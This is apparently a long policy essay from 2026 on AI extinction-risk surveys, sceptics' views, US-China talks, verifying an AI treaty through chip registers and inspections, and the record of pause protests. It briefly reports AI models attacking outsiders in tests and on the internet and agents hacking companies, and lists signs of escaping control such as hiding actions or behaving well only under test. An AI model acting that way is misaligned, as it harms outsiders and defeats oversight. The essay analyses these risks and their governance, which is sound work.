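An AI that escaped control would need a way to kill people on a vast scale, and a reason to do it, or at least no reason not to. It would also depend on power stations and chip factories that people operate, so killing everyone early would be a poor plan if it needed to keep running. That protection would weaken as robots improved. Erdil, who is not an alarmist, expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. Running a power station is much harder than folding laundry, but many people also thought robots were a long way from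 folding laundry.

No experiment can show whether an AI that doesn't exist yet would kill everyone, so people ask researchers instead. In the largest survey to date, a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that their answers were very different from the headlines about doom. The 3% figure in Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) apparently comes from the same survey.

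The 3% reflects researchers' main worry, not a probability. Researchers who worry more about something else may still take the danger seriously, just as a homeowner who worries more about damp than fire may still buy fire insurance. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, Severin Field found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

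The last large survey to ask for a probability is from 2023, when models were far weaker. Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts invited people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those invited. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

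Critics objected early on, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* and elsewhere. Knowing how to build AI does not make somebody good at forecasting what it will do to civilisation. The answers were not very coherent either. Other respondents were asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and gave a median of 10%. That was higher than the median for the broader question, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The wording also counts a world in which everybody survives but machines are permanently in charge. Most people would hate that, but it is not what Trazzi described.

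Newer estimates mostly show how much the result depends on who answers. At an event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the probability was about 50% before the event began, presumably because worried people are more likely to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 AI models, and their median answer was 10%. The models learned from what people have written about the subject, so this figure is closer to a summary of the debate than to a new opinion.

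The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, came out in February. It concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause an irrecoverable loss of human control, but that they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss of control was. On deliberate misuse, the report noted that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. A treaty that kept models weaker would also reduce this danger, which does not depend on an AI having bad intentions.

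Suppose the old median of 5% is about right. It falls below the 10% at which stopping became worthwhile in the two-country example, though the mean of 16.2% is above it. But that example treated catastrophe as only a few times worse than losing the race, and anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than that should accept a lower threshold. In the earlier calculation about delayed medicine, a five-year halt had to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to save more lives than the delay would lose. A treaty that removed a tenth of a 5% risk would lower it by 0.5 points, which would be enough if all of that risk were extinction. At these levels, whether a treaty would reduce the risk matters more to the decision than whether the risk is 5% or 15%.

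### The sceptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known argument against drastic measures in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. In their view, a new ability in the laboratory changes nothing until companies build products with it and workers and institutions learn to use them. That process has usually taken decades, particularly where mistakes can kill people. A gradual change would leave time to notice and correct problems.

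They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that an AI could be brilliant and still have only the access people gave it. People could limit that access, audit its work and keep the ability to switch it off. Some people fear that an AI would pursue a goal by catastrophic means, but nobody, they say, would put such a system in charge of anything important, because it would have failed in small ways first and its owner would have fixed it or stopped using it.

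They would therefore rather make society more resilient, for instance through better computer security, than restrict who can build AI. They think restrictions would concentrate control of the technology among a few and leave everyone dependent on protection that might fail. This is a serious objection to a treaty even for someone who puts the danger at 5%. In a follow-up essay in September 2025, they stressed that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable.

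In one respect, the events of 2026 went roughly as their theory predicts. Dangerous behaviour showed up in tests before it caused a disaster, people investigated, and the companies changed their procedures.

It also went wrong in a way that should trouble them, because the warning signs appeared on the real internet, in tests meant to keep models contained, and Anthropic took months to recognise how far the models themselves were at fault. The argument from slow adoption has a bigger flaw, because it fits hospitals and banks much better than AI companies. Anthropic had no regulator to persuade or patients to protect, and the share of its research led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. If that process produces superintelligence, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy will not delay it much.

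Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count. They are right that the estimates are unreliable, but a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to allow the next training run.

### Evidence that could change minds

Some of this will become clearer soon. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027, and he expects superintelligence the same year. If neither happens by the end of 2027, he should push his dates back. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the main online games shop. If AI progress keeps speeding up for a year without a matching increase in chips, his 20% is too low. That is a more telling test of his view than the video game prediction.

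A sceptic should worry more about control if a model hid what it was doing, kept working towards a goal after its task had ended, or behaved well in every test but badly with customers. Even a failed attempt that hurt nobody would be enough. The marchers should worry less if models stopped attacking outsiders, even in tests they mistook for real work, and if this held as the models became more capable. Researchers could check within months whether the attacks had stopped in such tests, if they can make the tests realistic enough to fool the models, which is getting harder with every release.

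The chance of extinction is the hardest part to test, because any observation that settled it would come too late to be useful. A new survey would help a little if it used the 2023 wording to ask for a probability and more than 15% of researchers replied.

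## Whether the United States and China could agree and check compliance

A treaty reduces the danger from AI only if the United States and China both sign it and each can tell whether the other is complying. In the autumn of 2026, the two governments set up a new dialogue on AI risks while also tightening their export controls against each other.

### The September incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments should hold talks on AI. Trump lowered expectations before he and Xi met again in Washington in September, saying he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and thought China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report.

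*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

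The governments announced this in almost identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The main difference is that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, and China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the change and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). As the administration uses the term, a "super intelligence incident" could involve an ordinary chatbot.

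The two sides also disagree about where to negotiate. China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that it would keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States has shown little interest in that, and took part only at working level when all 193 UN members met in July for their first dialogue on governing AI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Each country is also gathering its own partners. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, and 24 have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

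In a speech on 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the plan includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

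An incident channel can still be worth having. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and less than seven weeks later they signed a treaty with Britain banning most nuclear tests. But the three countries had been negotiating over tests since 1958, and the United States and China are not known to be negotiating any limit on AI development.

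### What happened in Shenzhen

On 19 November Trump told the APEC leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026). He then met Xi for about an hour. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

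Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the strongest version, but it relies on an NBC interview in which Trump said that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Xinhua mentions no guardrails. China's foreign ministry reported that Trump called for cooperation but described no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

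The closest account from a major news agency is a Reuters report on a Fox News interview, relayed by News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). Trump told Fox that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules. Together, these accounts support a shared attitude, as Trump described it, but not an agreement. He may have meant both what he told Fox and his attack on "globalist" regulation, since a president can object to a world regulator and still be willing to make a deal with Xi.

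Bessent made a more definite claim the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would cover a drone choosing a target, but later only of launching a "major military operation", which might not. Xi's general call for human control is compatible with either, but Xinhua's account does not mention a military agreement. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the agreement Bessent described would extend an existing principle.

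The marchers had asked the two presidents to stop the AI race, and nothing reported from Shenzhen would slow it. There is no sign that the march affected the talks, and the governments had agreed on the incident channel seven weeks before the march. The outcome overlaps with the early steps MIRI recommends, which include direct lines between officials. But MIRI also recommends that each country start tracking its own chips, and neither has announced that it will do so for this purpose.

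It is also unclear whether China would accept a joint slowdown. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety group, visited OpenAI's headquarters in October. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs its international work, said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). No public answer from the Chinese government has turned up. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

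### Chip and export controls

The US Commerce Department announced its rule on foreign data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Castillo and Kurtenbach report that experts said the rule closed a loophole that had given Chinese companies remote access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The best Nvidia chip China can still buy is the second-tier H200, which requires a licence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to make its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. That same week, Maxwell reported that the United States and nine allies had signed a pact to secure the AI supply chain against China.

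In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

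American export controls could make a treaty harder to check because they push China to make its own chips. American officials can estimate from sales records how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies have, but they have no such records for chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make.

US export controls on chips give Washington something to offer. It could let China buy better chips in return for inspections, but those chips would speed up the AI development that the agreement was meant to limit. Beijing may also suspect that any proposed limit on compute is another way to keep China behind. The marchers could reply that their treaty would also bind American companies, which would lose more because they are ahead.

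### How inspectors could check

Nobody can tell from outside a building how intelligent the AI inside it is, so most proposals start with the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examined how states could oversee projects that use thousands of advanced chips without exposing each other's secrets. It identified six largely independent methods: one relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. It also warned that many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

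Governments would begin by registering chips. It helps that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Each new chip would get an identity number and a registry entry recording its owner and location. Owners would report every sale and every chip they scrapped.

Whoever keeps the register also needs a way to detect when a chip has moved. A trusted server can send a chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Frankfurt gets the reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres, because the signal has to travel both ways. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that uses such delays to estimate where its chips are.

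China may not trust tracking devices in AI chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features and remote shutdown switches in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing. Both countries would probably have to examine the design of any tracking device, and each would want to pick samples at random and take them apart.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They did so while the United States was enforcing export controls. A treaty register of chips would start with gaps at least that large.

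The next step is to inspect data centres. Inspectors would compare the chips on site with the register, seal equipment and install cameras. They would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a company secretly uses a share *c* of its chips for forbidden training, and inspectors examine *n* chips at random. The chance that they find at least one offending chip is

1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ.

If the company misuses 1% of its chips, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including one of them, whether the building holds ten thousand chips or a million. If it misuses 0.1%, inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling works only if inspectors can tell what a chip has been used for, and only in buildings they know about.

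Metering is meant to solve the first of these problems. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that each chip should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it is training, a short code calculated from the model's current weights. The developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the run and check that they got the same fingerprints. A fingerprint that matched nothing in the records would be evidence of an undeclared run. If every fingerprint matched, inspectors could add up the operations and compare the total with the limit. They could do this work on a secure computer inside the data centre, so that the model never left the building.

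Monitoring devices on the network cables could provide a second check without relying on the chips. Training usually requires large groups of chips to exchange a lot of data, while a chatbot can answer customers on a much smaller group. The devices could therefore detect a training run, or limit traffic enough to make a large run impractical. But modern reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its training writing answers.

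A complete shutdown would be easier to verify than a limit, though chatbot users would be less willing to accept a shutdown. Inspectors can seal a disconnected chip in a warehouse and check the seal a month later, without knowing anything about the chip's software.

Finally, governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, for instance with money, asylum and a safe way to contact inspectors. The sampling formula applies to people too. If 200 people work on a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 87%.

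The history of biological weapons is a reason not to rely on that number. The Soviet Union signed a ban in 1972, then ran a secret weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected this, but learned many of the details only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. People who fear prison for themselves or their families do not act independently. An AI project may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

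Using several methods at once catches more violations. If six independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, one violation in 64 would escape them all. But someone who trains a model on unregistered chips in an unknown building avoids the three methods that rely on hardware. If the other three each still had a 50% chance, one such violation in eight would escape.

### From sixteen chips to a hundred thousand

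MIRI's draft would let people keep the equivalent of sixteen H100 chips without monitoring. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run typically uses about 40% of that capacity. A day has 86,400 seconds, so sixteen chips perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations a day.

The draft limits a training run to 10²⁴ operations. A hobbyist with sixteen chips would need about five years to reach that limit, and so is not much of a threat.

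Larger clusters and better algorithms change this quickly. The table shows how long it would take to train a model as good as one that needs 10²⁴ operations today. As before, the assumptions are that the compute needed falls by two-thirds every year and that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts.

| Chips | Electricity | Starting today | Starting in two years | Starting in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
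| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 200 days | 22 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 3 days | 9 hours |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 46 minutes | 5 minutes |

Someone with sixteen chips could have such a model in about half the time, including the wait, if they waited a year and a half for better methods and then trained for eleven months instead of starting at once. This is why MIRI's draft would restrict research as well as compute.

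The middle row is the most worrying for inspectors. A thousand chips could fit in an ordinary industrial building and break the limit in a month, but a cheater using them would not reach the frontier quickly. A run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly five times the estimated total for GPT-4, would take about eight years with today's methods. After two more years of progress in methods, it would take less than eleven months. Finding a site of this size within a year or so might therefore be soon enough at first, but inspectors would have to find it faster as methods improved.

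### What arms control can teach

Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, argued in the 1980s that inspectors need to catch any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. By this standard, an AI treaty could allow for some missing chips, as long as neither side could use them to gain a decisive lead before the other noticed.

Inspectors could check compliance with nuclear treaties by counting weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It required a unique identifier for every missile and bomber and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. A chip register would use the same method, but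 it would have to cover millions of chips, each small enough to fit in a suitcase.

Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much material is dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that amount doesn't change from year to year. Nobody knows how much computing power is enough to train a dangerous AI model, and the amount needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds every year. Plutonium is also hard to make, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive that an inspector at a factory gate wouldn't find.

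However, chips are easier to monitor than plutonium in some ways. They need a lot of electricity, and they fail or become outdated within years, while plutonium stays usable for far longer. A government that secretly stockpiled chips would have to keep replacing them, and each purchase would give inspectors another chance to detect the stockpile.

Chemical weapons are a closer comparison because the same plant can make pesticide or poison gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into lists by how dangerous and how commercially useful they are. Phosgene, for example, was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is also used to make plastics, so a factory that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year has to declare it. Inspectors visit commercial sites under rules that protect trade secrets. MIRI's draft is tiered like the convention's lists, with stricter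 checks on larger training runs.

By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. But members may not declare everything they have. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over its declared stockpile, yet investigators blamed its government for a sarin attack in 2017. The convention also allows a member to demand an inspection of any suspicious site at short notice, but no country is known to have used that right, probably because even a correct accusation can harm the accuser politically.

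These examples suggest that two rivals who both want an agreement can inspect each other without much trust, but they offer less guidance on how to reach one. New START expired in February 2026. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but no new arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes. An early agreement on AI would be surprising if they could not agree on weapons that their governments have counted for half a century.

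### Secret sites, other countries and released models

The most obvious objection is that either country could build a secret data centre. Its chance of staying hidden would depend mostly on its size. A site with 100,000 chips uses 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Intelligence agencies have found smaller sites, including Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow, which Western governments exposed in 2009 before it was finished. But inspectors who regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s missed a large secret programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War.

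A cheater could also divide the work among many small sites. The company Prime Intellect showed this was possible in 2024 by training a model with 10 billion weights on chips spread over three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² operations, a small fraction of the draft's limit. Sixty-three groups of sixteen chips, about a thousand in all, could in principle exceed the limit in a month, though slow connections between the groups would make the run take longer. Registering small purchases would help, but it would reduce ordinary owners' privacy somewhat. Regulators could also look for one buyer behind many orders.

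Inspections might leak secrets. A Chinese inspector inside an American data centre might learn how its owner trains models, and an American inspector in China might learn where the army runs its models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe methods meant to reveal only whether a site obeyed the rules. Neither government is likely to rely on these methods until its own engineers have tried to break them, which is a good reason to start building them before there is a treaty.

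An agreement between the United States and China could cover about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, so other countries matter less at first. A United Nations scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of that computing power and China about 15%, as Tanner and colleagues report. The two would also have plenty of influence over other countries, most of which buy their chips from companies that the US government can restrict. However, these figures leave out smaller and unreported machines, and a country outside the agreement would have a strong incentive to buy more chips.

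The hardest objection to answer is that no treaty can recall copies of models that have already been released. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot let anyone download the weights of some of their models, and American businesses already use them. Maxwell mentions Airbnb's customer service agent, which runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Improving a released model is much easier than training a new one. The draft limits further training to 10²³ operations, which sixteen unmonitored chips could perform in about six months and a thousand could perform in three days.

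The treaty's supporters can reply that the models released so far have not caused the catastrophe they fear, and that running many copies of a model takes many chips. A chip register would therefore limit what people could do even with a model that nobody could recall. But this protection shrinks as models need less computing power to run, and each stronger model that a company releases before an agreement reduces what inspections could prevent.

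## Whether marches change policy

The marchers hope that large enough crowds will persuade governments to sign a treaty, which must happen before inspectors can check compliance. So far, their crowds have been small.

### AI protests since 2023

The first PauseAI protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, drew two people, its organiser and Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Campaigners announced protests in seven places in six countries for 21 October 2023, advertised as *Tomorrow the largest AI Safety protest ever*. A year later, PauseAI called a protest in London to urge the British government to secure a treaty at a summit in San Francisco, and the event page lists ten attendees.

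Pause IA's earlier actions in France are poorly documented. The group's *Presentation Document* sets out a plan for a day of talks in Paris on 8 or 9 February 2025, just before the AI summit, but it is unclear whether the event took place. No dates or attendance figures have been found for the protests that Fournes led.

In September 2025 a few campaigners went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month to demand that the company stop racing. Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi, who wanted Hassabis to commit publicly to a conditional pause, had to stop after about a week for medical reasons. Neither company gave in. Four months later Hassabis said he would be open to such a pause, but nothing shows that the hunger strike influenced him.

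The first sizeable march took place in London on 28 February 2026. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people, who demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* also puts the peak at about 300, and cites a co-organiser's count of 500 over the whole day. A volunteer writing for Extinction Rebellion UK remembered "thousands", which no other account supports. About half of the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a group concerned mainly with AI's present harms, so probably closer to 150 people came specifically for a pause.

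San Francisco's crowds were smaller that autumn. On 17 September about two dozen people rallied outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference, according to KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). On 20 October about two dozen stood outside OpenAI for "Freeze AI Now", a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses. They wanted Congress to regulate AI and development to stop in the meantime, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The organiser was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions had launched in August. The march on 14 November drew 150 people, a clear improvement, though a Saturday march should draw more people than a weekday rally.

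A week later, PauseAI held its largest rally yet in London. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at around 1,000, while a photo caption in *Vers l’IA-pocalypse?* (solidaritéS, 2026) puts it at 1,500. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) reports that hundreds more joined a London march by Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion on 5 December. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug asked for democratic oversight and regulation of AI but did not mention a treaty.

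### How fast the protests are growing

London's protests have grown. *One year of PauseAI UK* estimates, "very roughly", that attendance doubles every seven months. At that rate, February's 300 marchers would have become about 710 by 21 November. The actual turnout was 1,000 to 1,500, which implies doubling every four to five months.

PauseAI UK imagines a march of a million people in Westminster that forces the prime minister to open negotiations. Starting from 1,000, a crowd that doubles every seven months takes almost six years to reach a million, and one that doubles every five months takes just over four. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably be better than any human expert before 2029. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* similarly calculated that the group's other goal, 10,000 dedicated volunteers, would take about six years. In PauseAI UK's scenario, the march reaches a million sooner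 because an AI disaster frightens the public first.

The group expects advances in AI to bring in most of its recruits. It assumes that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about superhuman AI, and that these thresholds follow a bell curve. As AI improves, it passes more people's thresholds. If it starts four standard deviations below the average threshold and moves up one at a time, the worried share of the population rises from 0.003% to 0.13%, then to 2.3%, 16% and 50%. The first step multiplies the share by about 43 and the last by only about 3. If the model is right, the early growth rate is a poor guide to later growth, even if AI improves at a steady pace.

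Events in September fit the idea that news matters more than marches. Foot reported that after AI agents hacked companies and insiders warned of human extinction, tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days. PauseAI UK had spent three years building something for them to join, which was probably more useful than any single protest.

### What companies and officials did

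No company or government is known to have changed a policy because of an AI march. Campaigners have a better record when they lobby. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter from more than 60 British politicians, who criticised Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. Google had not given the government's AI Security Institute early access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK hints that the letter contributed to this, which is plausible but unproven.

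Politicians have also started to ask for some of what the marchers want. In September 2026 more than 70 British parliamentarians pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). In the same month, two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Their announcement of 3 September, which Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* links to, came before the walkout and the largest marches. Those protests therefore can't have prompted the bill, though they may have helped to keep the subject in the news.

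### Research on the effects of protest

The effects of a protest are hard to measure because people protest most where opinion is already changing. A town that holds a large rally and later votes differently might have done so without the rally.

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rain to get around this problem. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, an American conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the country. Rain kept people away from some of them, more or less at random. The researchers compared counties that had been equally likely to get rain that day, and then looked at the congressional elections of 2010. They estimated the effect of one extra protester as

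(votes in dry counties − votes in rainy counties) / (protesters in dry counties − protesters in rainy counties).

For example, if dry counties averaged 1,000 protesters and similar rainy ones averaged 600, and Republicans later averaged 4,000 more votes in the dry counties, each extra protester would have added ten Republican votes. The actual estimates were roughly seven to fourteen votes per protester. Local Tea Party groups were also stronger where the weather had been good, and members of Congress from those districts voted more conservatively.

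Research on rain and the Tea Party rallies is the best evidence that a peaceful rally can change votes, provided that the rain affected the later election only through the rallies. But the Tea Party had hundreds of thousands of protesters and a major party eager for their support. Even at fourteen votes per protester, 500 marchers in Paris would move 7,000 votes in a country with about 49 million registered voters.

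*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020), a study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near peaceful protests. Violent protests pushed news coverage towards crime and disorder. Wasow used differences in rainfall to estimate that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5 and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the election.

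PauseAI's strict rule against violence therefore looks wise. But the peaceful protests of the 1960s had the most influence when police or mobs attacked them, because the press covered the attacks. Nobody was likely to attack people on a two-hour walk along the Seine, so the organisers needed another way to attract reporters.

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist, and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed once 3.5% of the population took part at its peak, a figure activists often quote. In a 2020 update, Chenoweth identified two exceptions, in Brunei and Bahrain, and warned against treating the figure as a law.

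In France, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people. *France en colère* (Nacer, 2026) reported that the marches of employees and school students on 5 November 2026 drew 600,000 people according to the interior ministry and 1.6 million according to the unions. That is between 0.9% and 2.3% of the population, so even those marches did not reach 3.5%.

The campaigns in Chenoweth's data mostly tried to bring down a government or drive out an occupier. Such a government depends on its soldiers, officials and workers, and may fall when enough of them stop obeying. Neither Trump nor Xi depends on the French in this way, so 2.4 million people in Paris could not force either of them to sign a treaty. Chenoweth's figure may also reflect a campaign's popularity more than the power of its crowds, since a campaign that can bring out one person in thirty has usually persuaded many more who stay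 at home.

### The Nuclear Freeze

The closest precedent is the Nuclear Freeze, an American movement of the early 1980s. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, wrote its founding text in 1980. She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and new missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. Like the Paris marchers, Forsberg wanted rivals to stop together, under an agreement each could verify.

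The nuclear freeze movement was several hundred times larger than the Paris march. About a million people demonstrated in New York on 12 June 1982. That autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that put it on the ballot. In 1983 the House passed a non-binding resolution supporting a freeze, but the Senate rejected it. In 1984 the Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze and lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan.

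Irreplaceable tells its supporters that a million people filled Central Park and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". Its account leaves out that neither country froze its arsenal and that the Soviet Union walked out of talks on missiles in Europe in November 1983. The treaty that eliminated those missiles came in 1987, five years after the march.

Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the campaigns against nuclear weapons, thinks worldwide protest pushed Reagan towards negotiation and encouraged Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. Others give more credit to Gorbachev's need to cut military spending, Reagan's horror of nuclear war, or the American arms build-up. The movement probably made it easier for an American president to sign a treaty, but a treaty wasn't possible until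 the Soviet Union had a new leader.

Forsberg also had some advantages over the AI marchers. Everyone knew what had happened at Hiroshima, while the catastrophe the marchers fear has never happened. A nuclear freeze would not have delayed any medicines. She also won votes, which gave politicians better evidence of public support than the crowd that filled a park.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the recent set of local ballot measures on data centres in the United States. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 measures, by CNBC's count. Most voters were probably thinking of electricity bills and water rather than extinction. A treaty campaign that wanted to copy the Freeze could try to put its own demand on a local ballot.

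### What polls show

No French poll from 2025 or 2026 on an AI pause or treaty has turned up. The closest evidence is a spring 2025 survey of France and 24 other countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 16% were more excited than concerned. People can worry about AI in daily life without wanting to ban superintelligence, so French support for the marchers' demand remains unknown.

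The Future of Life Institute and Gallup, which worked with a technology and national security think tank, have asked Americans more direct questions. In 2023, YouGov asked people in Britain the question closest to the marchers' demand, in a poll for the campaign group Control AI (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023).

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
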